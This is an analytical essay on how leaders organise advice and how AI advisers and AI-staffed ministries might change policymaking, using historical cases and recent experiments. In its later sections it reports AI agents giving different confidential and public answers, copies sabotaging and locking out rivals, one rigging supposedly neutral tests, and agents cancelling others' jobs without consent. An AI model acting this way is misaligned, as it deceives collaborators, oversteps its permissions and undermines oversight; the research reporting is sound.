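In January 2001 a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years and proposed a national homeland security agency. The press barely covered the report, and President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined a briefing. In March a Republican congressman, Mac Thornberry, introduced a bill to create the agency, but Congress did not act on it. The government ignored the commission for eight months, even though the commission had serious members, a clear main proposal and draft legislation.

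After the attacks of 11 September, journalists rediscovered the report. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who had not been keenly interested in the idea before, called Hart and Rudman to testify and introduced his own bill. Bush resisted a new department until June 2002, then proposed one himself. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security that November. Like some other policy solutions, the proposal already existed when politicians began looking for one. A congressional aide told Tama that there would have been no department without the commission. This claim is hard to verify, because the government would have been under great pressure to reorganize in some way even if the commission had never existed.

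The law passed about 22 months after the report, just inside Tama's two-year limit. If the attacks had come three months later and Congress had taken as long to respond, the law would have passed after the limit. The commission's members had no control over this timing, and even a wiser adviser would have had very little.

The delay also changed what the government did. The commission wanted to form its agency from the emergency management agency, the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol. The new department absorbed many more agencies than these four and had about 180,000 employees. Similarly, if a deadly outbreak in a school finally made the ventilation refit urgent, a government might order new equipment for every public building at once, including the many where the air was already fine.

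## The design of advisory processes around a leader

The commission that warned in January 2001 of an attack on American soil could not get a meeting with the president. An AI that a leader consults every day would have that access, but the leader would still hear it alongside ministers, generals and officials with agencies to protect. How a leader arranges these advisers affects which options are considered fairly and how much the agencies know about decisions they will have to carry out.

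### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed using rivalry between agencies instead of suppressing it. Under multiple advocacy, a leader makes sure each serious option has an advocate, gives weaker advocates extra help, and has someone watch for faults in the process. George developed the approach from American decisions about whether to make commitments, intervene or escalate abroad.

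He found nine "malfunctions." In three, options are left out because the leader and advisers agree too quickly, their debate covers only part of the range, or nobody speaks for an unpopular choice. In two others, advisers settle their differences privately and present a united front, or agree among themselves that the leader must face a hard decision without telling the leader. In the remaining four, the leader fails to check information or advice properly, by relying on a single source, letting only a plan's supporters test its assumptions, hearing an objection without having anyone examine it, or accepting a consensus without asking how it came about.

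The advance through Korea in November 1950 is often cited as an example of advisers keeping quiet. In this account, senior officials feared that General MacArthur's march towards the Chinese border would bring China into the war, but none of them asked President Truman to change his orders. George noted that some participants later disputed this. Chinese troops had dropped out of sight after early November, and by 21 November Secretary of State Dean Acheson was fairly optimistic. If those participants are right, Truman's advisers had stopped worrying, and encouraging them to speak up would have achieved little. A superhuman AI adviser that could explain where the Chinese troops had gone would have helped much more.

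George argued that multiple advocacy works only if no advocate has far more influence, information, skill or analytical staff than the others, the leader takes part, and there is enough time for debate. In the ventilation case, the health ministry would need economists as good as the finance ministry's, and the prime minister would have to spend more than one morning on the refit.

The leader would also need a neutral manager, whom George called the custodian. In Washington this would be the president's national security adviser. The custodian decides who should take part in the discussion. The custodian should not recommend policies, defend them in public, protect the president's political interests or carry out decisions, because each of these jobs gives the custodian a reason to favour one side.

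Some experimental evidence supports letting advisers disagree. George cites a simulation of 58 investment committees, each with three business students. Conflicting goals seemed to help the committees analyse the problem but made them less likely to reach agreement. These committees had no leader, however, and George suggests that a leader who listened and then decided could get the better analysis without the deadlock.

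### Destler's objections

In *Comment*, a response to George, Destler (1972) objected that George had carefully defined the custodian's job but had not explained where the custodian would get the power to do it. George modeled the custodian on Robert Cutler, who managed President Eisenhower's National Security Council and rarely pushed policies of his own. Destler thought Cutler had far less influence than the job would require.

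Destler also distinguished the contest over a decision from the contest over what officials do afterwards. He quoted Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, who called the belief that officials consistently follow presidential orders "nonsense." A president who picks one adviser's option also snubs the others. Destler cited Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, who wrote that presidents therefore listen more to the person who must carry out a decision than to a "kibitzer" with no such responsibility.

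George replied in the same issue of the American Political Science Review (1972). His article had already conceded that its evidence came from a special class of foreign policy decisions, and that good decisions matter most when they are irreversible. In a 1980 book he accepted that the system would not suit some presidents. These limits are sensible, but they don't give a custodian any hold over a defence secretary. Only the president's visible support can do that, so the leader's participation is probably the most important of the three conditions.

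Moens, in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, tested multiple advocacy on four decisions from President Carter's first two years, including the opening of full relations with China and the response to the fall of the Shah of Iran. When the advisers already agreed, debate did not produce a range of options, and the process improved if the custodian broke George's rule against joining in. Moens blamed the system's later collapse on the custodian, who stopped letting information and people reach the debate freely.

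### Solarium, the Bay of Pigs and the ExCom

Three American cases show how much the arrangement can matter.

| Case | How the president heard advice | Who had no part | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Solarium, 1953 | Three teams each argued for a different Soviet policy | Supporters of an ultimatum to the Soviet Union | A clear record of which differences remained unsettled |
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | The CIA presented and defended its own plan | Most of the government's Cuba specialists and intelligence analysts | An independent estimate of the chance of success |
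| ExCom, 1962 | A small group compared several options | Congress and allies, until the choice was made | The short-range nuclear weapons already in Cuba |

Eisenhower set up Solarium to review the strategy he had inherited. Three teams of about seven members each worked for roughly five weeks. One argued for continuing to contain the Soviet Union, another for drawing a line and threatening nuclear war if the Soviets crossed it, and the third for pushing back Soviet power. Eisenhower had dropped a fourth option, roughly an ultimatum, before the teams started. In July the teams presented their cases to him and his senior officials in a single day.

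Solarium met George's conditions better than almost any other case, but the review had no deadline and the teams would not have to carry out the result. The policy Eisenhower approved in October combined containment with greater reliance on nuclear weapons. Its wording was so loose that the State and Defense departments then disagreed about when commanders could use those weapons. The teams had argued clearly, but the language became vague when officials had to write a policy that every department could accept.

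In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. The CIA had not asked its own analysts whether Cubans would rise up in support. The head of intelligence at the State Department asked to study the question, and the secretary of state refused. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed an early version of the plan and gave it a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for that phrase later said he had meant about 30%, but President Kennedy's circle took it as encouragement. Planners then moved the landing to a site cut off by swamp from the mountains where the exiles were supposed to hide if they failed, and Kennedy did not grasp the change.

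Kennedy had nearly three months to examine the Bay of Pigs plan in 1961 and only about a week to choose the blockade in 1962, so time does not explain why the second process was better. In the ExCom, he encouraged people to argue outside their own specialities, stayed away from some meetings so that they would speak freely, and included a former ambassador to Moscow. George reports that two of his students compared the cases against a psychologist's rules for leading discussions and found that Kennedy had broken most of the rules in 1961 and followed them in 1962.

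The contrast is persuasive because the president and many of the advisers were the same, but it rests on only two cases. Kennedy also had much better photographs in 1962, and people judge the ExCom kindly partly because Khrushchev backed down. The ExCom wasn't fully open either, since Kennedy kept his secret offer on the missiles in Turkey from most of its members. Acheson, who had less influence there than he'd had under Truman, disliked the arrangement.

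Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, a superhuman adviser could have asked what the Joint Chiefs meant by a "fair" chance of success and pointed out the swamp around the landing site. During the 1962 missile crisis, it could have reported the nuclear weapons in Cuba only if some trace of them had reached Washington.

### Evidence from other countries

In *Bureaucracies at War*, Jost examines why states start conflicts they then lose, using an original dataset covering many countries, along with detailed histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China’s International Crises*, Jost (2023) sorts the links between leaders and their diplomatic, military and intelligence agencies into three types. In integrated institutions, agencies take part in decisions and can see and challenge one another's information. In siloed institutions,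 agencies report to the leader but not to one another. Fragmented institutions largely shut the agencies out.

Jost found that leaders with integrated institutions miscalculated less. Agencies had better ways to get information to these leaders, and competition improved the information because an agency is less likely to exaggerate when a rival can check its claims. These findings support George's basic idea with evidence from well beyond the US government.

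The finding doesn't prove that changing the institutions would change the results, because a cautious leader might both consult more widely and start fewer hopeless wars. The histories help because they trace what leaders heard, but they cover only four countries, which is too few to settle the question. Jost also explains why leaders accept bad information. Officials who meet regularly, share what they know and have access to the leader are well placed to punish the leader, so a leader who fears a coup or a revolt may prefer to keep them apart.

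### Four places for a superhuman adviser

As one advocate among several, the AI could argue for options that no agency wants to sponsor. George recounts that in the Nixon administration almost nobody outside one branch of the Army wanted biological weapons, but neither the defence secretary nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. The question reached Nixon only because a new procedure required a study of the options. The AI could likewise bring the leader the case for the ventilation refit, which has no other advocate.

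The ministries would probably answer that the AI doesn't have to run any schools. They might also let it object at every meeting and then ignore it, much as President Johnson's officials did with George Ball, who argued against escalation in Vietnam. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of later research, found that an appointed critic helps somewhat but is hard to use well. The prime minister would gain an option and an honest forecast. But officials who expect to lose every argument to the AI may stop volunteering what they know, including things nobody has written down.

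Giving each ministry the same AI as staff would remove much of the imbalance between advocates that worried George. It would also help where all the advocates are poorly informed. In 1954 American officials argued vigorously over whether to rescue French troops besieged at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. George thought the debate worked unusually well, although nobody in it had an adequate analysis of the situation.

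Each ministry would ask the AI for the strongest honest case for its own position, then leave out the inconvenient parts of the answer. The prime minister would read four excellent papers that seem to reflect real disagreement, although the same model wrote them all and would favour a single option if it weren't told which ministry it was working for. Solarium's teams also argued assigned cases, but their members had different experience to draw on.

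Agreement among advisers would also mislead the prime minister. Suppose a plan is as likely to be good as bad, and each adviser judges such plans correctly 80% of the time. If four independent advisers all approve it, the odds that it is good are 4⁴ to 1, or 256 to 1. If all four have repeated one model's answer, the odds are only 4 to 1. A better AI would raise the odds in the second case, but the prime minister would still have only one opinion and might count it as four. Some disagreement would be real, because ministries have different data and goals, and because advisers' posts affect what they know, as the study of Cold War crises found. The prime minister could identify the real disagreement by asking the AI the same question directly and making each ministry show what it had asked.

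An AI might stay neutral more easily than a person as custodian of the advisory process, because it has no department to return to and no career to protect. Critics accused McGeorge Bundy, who held that role as national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, of drifting from arbiter to advocate. In a case like the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, an AI could read every paper, notice that nobody had consulted the Cuba specialists, and insist that they attend the meetings.

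Agencies could respond by settling their differences before the AI saw them. They could also submit their favourite option between two absurd ones, as officials in Washington did with Eisenhower's and Nixon's staffs. A superhuman custodian would probably notice both tactics, but it could not make a minister send a dissenting expert unless the prime minister backed it. The prime minister would get a reliable account of what was missing from the debate. Moens advises that a custodian should sometimes join the debate, but this would be risky for an AI because officials might drop their own arguments once they knew which option it preferred.

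George's rule against carrying out decisions would also have a drawback, because somebody other than the custodian would have to do the kind of follow-up that Frances Townsend did on the FBI.

**Private counsel to the leader.** The leader asks the AI alone, which is quick, avoids leaks and lets the leader admit ignorance without embarrassment. It would appeal most to the leaders Jost describes, who could get some of the benefit of good advice without giving officials more power over them.

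The agencies would see only the resulting order, so they couldn't correct a false assumption in the leader's question, and they would have little reason to defend a choice they had no part in. Some would reopen the argument while carrying out the order, and others would try to guess what the leader asks the AI and plant facts that help their case in the reports it reads. The leader would get candid advice but lose information that officials have and the AI doesn't, for example that the schools' wiring can't support the fans. If the AI had full access to government files, it would miss less, though officials might then write less down.

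### The letter about President Trump and Grok

An October letter published by House Judiciary Democrats (2026) concerns a leader's possible private use of AI for advice. In it, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, asked whether President Trump had sought advice on his official duties from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company. They told him to preserve his and his staff's exchanges with AI chatbots. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that they also requested a closed-door briefing on records, security and contracts with AI companies.

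The letter relies on press reports. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, attributes the central report to an official who was in the room. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an AFP story in the Korea Times, separates what reporters have found from what the letter implies.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Raskin and Garcia wrote on 28 October and asked for a briefing by 11 November | The letter itself |
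| Trump spent hours questioning Grok at a meeting with Musk in December 2025 | An official who was present, speaking to TIME |
| Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate | Press reports |
| American forces captured Maduro a few weeks later | Not in dispute |
| Grok's answer determined the operation | No evidence has emerged |
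| Grok had a part in a strike on an Iranian school or a false report about a Chinese ship, both of which the letter cites | Neither episode establishes it |

According to these reports, Trump asked for a forecast of public opinion, and nobody has shown that Grok recommended the operation. Musk was also in the room, so the advice was less private than a leader might want. Raskin and Garcia are Trump's political opponents and wrote a few days before an election, but that has no bearing on whether the reports are true. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires. No public account of the briefing seems to have followed.

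There also seems to be no public account of what the State Department or the CIA told Trump about the same question, so it is unclear whether Grok's forecast replaced their advice, agreed with it or made no difference. Trump reportedly thought Grok was "ingenious" after exiled Venezuelans in the United States celebrated the capture. One correct forecast is a very short track record, and the exiles' celebrations are weak evidence about people still in Venezuela.

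Raskin and Garcia argue that the exchanges belong to the public under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. The public could eventually learn from the records what Trump asked and when, but normally can't request them until five years after a president leaves office. To correct a wrong answer, an official who knew Venezuela well would have needed to see it before the operation.

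## Whether agencies staffed by AI would keep their parochial interests

A leader who gets advice from an AI in private must still send the order to agencies staffed by people. Education officials protect the school timetable partly because they have spent decades working with schools, and generals who rose by commanding tanks tend to value tanks. If AI systems did the staff work instead, the agencies might treat the ventilation refit differently, depending on which sources of parochialism would disappear with the human staff.

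### Where parochialism comes from

| Source | Effect on human staff | With AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mission | The law tells an agency what to care about | Remains, because officials would write the mission into the AI's instructions |
| Performance measures | Staff work on whatever their superiors count | Remains, and probably grows stronger |
| Budget | Paying for another agency's project leaves less for their own | Remains while agencies have separate budgets |
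| Careers | Agencies promote people who serve their aims | Mostly disappears, except among the people in charge |
| Specialized information | Staff see one part of the world in detail | Remains unless agencies share their records |
| Shared culture | People who train and work together come to think alike | Depends on whether agencies use the same model |

Career incentives would change the most. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) draws on an account of public service as a bargain in which officials accept limits on their discretion in return for secure jobs and predictable promotion. The prospect of losing these keeps officials within those limits. An AI has no pension to lose, so it has no personal reason to inflate a budget or to agree with a superior who is wrong.

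An AI official may behave as if it had a career. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents discuss a promotion, a political endorsement or the submission of a research paper. At each turn, an agent gave one answer for its partner to see and another that it was told was confidential. The two answers normally supported different decisions about 3% of the time. When the researchers gave an agent reasons to stay on good terms with its partner, this rose to roughly 40%, though it was only 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and above 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the confidential answers mentioned "career risk". The researchers had written the pressure into the prompts, and a confidential answer doesn't necessarily reveal what a model would otherwise do. But a ministry that told its AI to act as a loyal deputy director might also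 make it as cautious as a human in that job.

If every ministry used the same model, culture could become more uniform across the government. Schmitz and Bryson worry about this because officials with different moral outlooks correct one another and sometimes refuse bad orders. Identical systems can also make the same choice when they ought to split up. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine jobs were waiting for two services, one that could handle six jobs and one that could handle two. In all 24 trials where the agents saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger service, so they completed six jobs when eight were possible.

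### Two ministries with the same model

Suppose the health and education ministries each use a copy of the same superhuman model. The ministries must decide whether to refit two schools, Ash and Birch, during term or wait until the summer. Refitting during term gives pupils cleaner air sooner but closes classrooms. The health ministry holds the sickness records, and the education ministry holds the timetables and building plans.

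| School | Sick days prevented by refitting in term (health's data) | Teaching days lost to closures (education's data) | Net gain in days at school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Birch | 2,000 | 5,000 | −3,000 |

The best plan is to refit Ash in term and Birch in the summer. But the health ministry has told its AI to minimize sick days, so it recommends refitting both in term. The education ministry has told its AI to minimize closures, so it recommends waiting until summer for both. Exchanging records would change neither recommendation, because each is already correct for the goal the ministry set.

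Suppose the prime minister tells both AIs to maximize the days pupils spend at school, but the ministries still keep separate records, so each AI knows only the average of the other ministry's figures. The health ministry's AI compares 3,000 and 2,000 sick days with an average of 3,500 days lost to closure, and recommends waiting at both schools. The education ministry's AI compares 2,000 and 5,000 days lost to closure with an average benefit of 2,500, and correctly picks Ash. The two copies disagree even though they have the same aim and reason perfectly. As Bendor and Hammond stressed about people, the copies still have to work out who should tell what to whom.

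Two AIs could exchange these figures instantly if data rules allowed it. Changing what each ministry is trying to achieve might take a new law, though a compromise can sometimes make that unnecessary. If the ministries agreed to refit just one school during term, both would choose Ash, which has the most sickness to prevent and the fewest closures. With other numbers, they could easily have preferred different schools.

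Copies of one model with incompatible instructions don't always look for a compromise. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and sabotaged one another's work, and some locked their rivals out of the system. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each of several models. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

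In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest and let the fastest program win. The copy assigned the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The four ministries could face the same tactic if they agreed to settle the refit with a trial in twenty schools. The education ministry's AI might suggest measuring the air in June, when the windows are open anyway. But real ministries have a cabinet to settle their disputes, and their instructions are seldom as incompatible as those the copies received.

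### Experiments with a common goal

Agents can also fail when they all want the same thing. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested groups of agents on 65 problems that they could solve only by pooling what they knew. In one problem, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. One knows that the river is almost level with a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across 15 models, the groups were right 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The agents tended to agree on whatever the shared facts suggested, without first asking what else the others knew.

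Newer models can do much better. In Anthropic's similar test, groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups using other models. Li and colleagues also didn't tell the agents that their information differed. A finance ministry's AI would surely know that the education ministry had other records, so these tests probably exaggerate the difficulty for real agencies.

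Dividing the work causes a different problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a manager with eight programmers to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because catching that many cases would cost $1,445 per patient even with perfect diagnosis. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times to see which goal the agents would put first.

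Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a safer team.

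Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and when they noticed a danger outside their assigned part, they often ignored it or left it to someone else. Single agents' average advantage across the five models fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap in the news task. An AI labelled the behaviour in the transcripts.

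Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work. In the case of the refit, this agent would be its owner. However, the experiment was very different from a ministry, because nine copies of one model worked on a single piece of software, with no law or budget dividing them.

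Peer pressure among AI staff can also work against an agent that objects. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated consultancies in which some agents refused to help with a proposal. Their colleagues stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them.

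### Experiments with separate users and unequal power

Ministries serve different ministers and groups of voters, so *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is closer to the problem of coordinating them. It compares giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone. The 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue of software changes before a deadline, a clinic's calendar, and shared orders and bookings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

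| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Software queue | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

In the shared orders and bookings, a single agent acting for everyone was also about twice as likely as separate agents to honour a user's special request. The separate agents nearly always passed the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before reading the message. In the computing scenarios, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

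GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and the runs in which this happened usually scored higher. A finance ministry that cancelled the education ministry's projects without its consent might also improve the overall result, but it would normally be breaking the law.

Most of these failures had fairly simple remedies. With four or eight users, adding a team leader told to rank jobs by value worked better than using one agent for everyone. In the clinic, a few firm instructions, including one to give urgent patients a same-day visit, raised success across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. But each scenario covered a small job with a known best answer. No user had a legal right to part of the budget, and nobody had to defend the result to voters.

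Unequal power can undo cooperation even when every agent uses the same model. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents take money from a shared pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to a limit of $120, so together they can safely take $60 a round. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. In the main results, five of six models kept the pool going in every run when the agents had equal power. When one agent, the "king", could choose last and take as much as it liked, four of the six models never reached the final round.

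A finance ministry also sees the other ministries' requests before it decides. But it answers to a prime minister and has far more reason to think about next year than a player in a twelve-round game. Borah ran each setting only five times, and many of the models are now old. The result is better evidence about the danger of giving one agent unlimited power than about how finance ministries behave.

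*Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes the only one of these experiments to simulate a ministry, but it offers limited evidence about parochialism. The simulated agency had about 100 agents in five tiers, from a minister down to clerks, and completed 86% of its 290 tasks in a simulated month. However, the framework's instructions count a task as complete once someone has initiated it, so that figure may include unfinished work. The simulation also had no rival ministry whose interests could conflict with the agency's.

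### The case that AI staff would dissolve parochialism

AI staff could remember everything any ministry had learned, so ministries would not lose a plan when an official changed jobs. They would have no promotion prospects to protect. Coordinating them would also be easy, since one system could read all four ministries' files before proposing a date for closing a classroom.

They might be especially useful for recommendations that no office is responsible for. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a Pentagon planner, describes a task that reached his desk at a national security agency weeks late, after several offices had received it by mistake. He thinks that an AI with access to organization charts and regulations would assign work faster and more accurately than people do, and could flag tasks that fit nobody's job. He also thinks an AI's lack of "ego" would help it leave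 unnecessary offices out of a decision. Yet he writes that automation "can't force people to care", and he doubts it would have saved this task. The task came from a deputy who left days later, depended on technology that did not exist, and had no standing body to oversee it.

The strongest argument for AI staff is that a government could change their aims quickly. Kennedy could not make the Army care about guerrilla warfare by giving speeches, and retraining its officers would have taken years. A prime minister could tell every ministry's AI to count days at school instead of closures, and every copy could switch that afternoon. This would work only where the head of government had the authority to change the instructions. In the United States, changing them would often require Congress's approval.

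### The case that AI staff would harden it

A human official can soften a narrow mandate with common sense or a phone call to a friend in another ministry. An AI told to minimize classroom closures might pursue only that goal, and argue for it better than any official could. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to follow their instructions closely, partly because agents that go beyond their assigned task can be dangerous. The same training makes problems that nobody assigned more likely to go unsolved.

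Much would then depend on who writes the AI's instructions. If each ministry writes its own, its leaders can build their interests into every memo without persuading any staff. The model's supplier might also influence it, and Schmitz and Bryson warn that AI systems may favour their providers' interests.

A later government would inherit an agency staffed by AI. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, considers an executive who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. With human staff, the executive must persuade many officials, some of whom may refuse or talk to journalists. An AI reviewer would be more obedient, and officials could keep revising a request until it passed. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty passed would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Peterson's argument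 rests on a formal model rather than observed cases. A superhuman reviewer would probably notice twenty versions of the same request, but it could have instructions to ignore the repetition.

Most agencies staffed by AI would probably keep their parochialism at first, because governments would start with the laws, budgets and databases they already have. But the parochialism would become easier to change, since much of it would be in written instructions instead of in thousands of people's habits. That would make agencies easier to reform, and also easier for a bad leader to misuse.

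### How far agencies have gone

Canter wrote in September 2026 that Pentagon staff officers had essentially the same duties as in 1956, such as writing papers, giving briefings and coordinating between offices. He expects AI to spread more slowly on classified networks, which agencies keep separate from other systems. Offices that work together could then move at very different speeds.

*Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that civilian officials described various uses of AI at a conference in October. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saved people about two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week. The National Institutes of Health had moved within a year from using AI for personal productivity to building applications for specific purposes. These are a few speakers' accounts, so they can't show how typical such uses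 are.

Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programs and security at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, by contrast, favoured keeping humans involved.

Rojas would let agents run without a person involved only where an agency had good risk management and had analysed its networks, and he wanted the agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role". That is sensible security, but it would also give each agent a narrow job and little information about anything else. For example, the Agriculture Department pays for school meals, and an American refit would close some school kitchens. An agent with access only to data on meal payments might process them all correctly without warning anybody that a school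 was about to lose its kitchen.

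## Whether a superhuman adviser could work around these obstacles

An AI adviser could read everything that political scientists have written about routines, turf and jurisdictions, and plan around them. A pessimist might still expect it to achieve little:

1. Advice has an effect only if organizations carry it out.
2. What organizations carry out depends on their routines, interests, jurisdictions, expertise and legal procedures.
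3. None of these changes with the quality of the advice.
4. So superhuman advice would fare about as well as good human advice.

The missile, drone and virus-test cases all support the second premise. The third premise is much easier to doubt, and researchers have tested something close to it in American cities.

### Whether better advice gets used more

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate with people. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases. They found that neither a city's administrative capacity nor the effectiveness of the change significantly predicted adoption. Collins (2024) points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that the cities adopted 25% of the changes whose measured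 effect was negative.

The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a communication the city already used or created a new one. New letters cost money, but DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They therefore attribute the pattern mainly to inertia, since a change to an existing message fits easily into the city's yearly routine. Experts and practitioners had expected evidence to matter more than it did.

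In a more encouraging result from Brazil, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that telling mayors about research on tax reminder letters made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send them. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33% increase, measured 15 to 24 months later, which implies a rise from roughly 30% to 40%. The policy was simple and largely under the mayor's control.

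Both studies concern small changes, so they can't show how a ministry would treat advice a hundred times more valuable than usual. But the American result weakens the pessimist's argument in one respect, because an adviser can choose whether the change it recommends fits an existing letter. The pessimist seems to count advice on the ventilation refit as good if it is right about ventilation. A superhuman adviser could also understand the ministries and word its recommendation to suit them.

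### Five workarounds

| Workaround | Obstacle it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the advice to existing programs | Routines | Work that no program covers |
| Find the advice an owner | Responsibility spread across agencies | Legal authority that nobody has yet |
| Draft every document | Too few expert staff | Signatures, fixed waiting times and physical work |
| Compensate the losers | Agency interests and veto players | Losses that money can't make up for |
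| Keep trying | Bad timing and busy leaders | Final refusals, and harm during the wait |

The AI could fit the refit into an existing program by asking schools to install ventilation whenever they replace a roof, since the contractors would already be there. But if a roof lasts 25 years, only about 4% of schools would get cleaner air each year. The education ministry would readily accept this version because the AI had already distorted its advice to suit the ministry.

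Finding an owner is partly a matter of reading the law. The AI might discover that the building ministry already has a forgotten power to set air standards for existing public buildings. The researcher Carl Shulman described a similar use in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. A president who wanted COVID-19 vaccines sooner could ask an AI what was slowing them down, and it would identify the regulation to cancel or the official to replace. Shulman also thinks that an adviser the leadership trusted would have pushed it to overrule the CDC on testing. (The policy that kept hospital laboratories waiting was the FDA's, a detail an AI would presumably get right.)

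This helps only if the leader has power over whoever is in the way. In Seattle, the state regulators who stopped the researchers' testing did not work for the president. If no agency has the necessary power, the legislature has to grant it.

An AI adviser would probably save the most work by drafting every document. Shulman argues that leaders often fail to get what they want because they can't find enough trusted experts to follow an order through the agencies, and that AI would end this shortage. For the refit, the adviser could write a contract for every school and answer every objection by the next morning, but it couldn't sign the contracts or install the ducts.

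Some delays would also remain. In the first part of his 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman accepts that calendar time can be a real limit, as it is in pregnancy, but says he has found no good example that would stop rapid industrial growth. Government has some clearer examples, such as the 30 or 60 days before an American rule takes effect. Legislators can shorten these periods, but an agency can't shorten them by writing a better rule.

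Ministries that gain from a policy may be unable to compensate those that lose, even when the country as a whole gains. Suppose that each year the refit saves the health ministry $300 million in hospital costs and saves parents and employers $600 million in lost work. It costs the education ministry $200 million in disruption, and the finance ministry $400 million more than it gets back in tax. The country gains $300 million a year, but the three ministries together lose $300 million. The health ministry couldn't fully compensate the other two even if it gave up its whole gain.

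The AI would have to propose a way, probably a tax, to collect some of the money from parents and employers, and the legislature would have to pass it. The finance ministry might also doubt that a later government would keep paying. Some losses aren't financial, and a committee chair who would lose jurisdiction over a subject may not want anything the AI can offer in exchange.

An AI could also keep trying for much longer than a commission. If each year brings a 10% chance of a good opportunity, such as a new minister or a winter of sick pupils, a commission that campaigns for two years has a 19% chance of getting one, while an AI that keeps its plan ready for ten years has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But pupils would breathe stale air in the meantime, and in a pandemic the delay could make the advice useless.

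### Whether AI can produce agreement

Shulman is optimistic largely because he thinks reliable AI advice would change what officials are blamed for. Officials often avoid a sensible risk because they would be blamed for a visible failure and get little credit for preventing a disaster. If everyone knew what a reliable AI had recommended, officials who followed it would have some protection from blame, while those who ignored it would look much worse when things went wrong. Shulman thinks that even 5% of voters could have an enormous effect if they took such advice seriously enough to switch parties over it.

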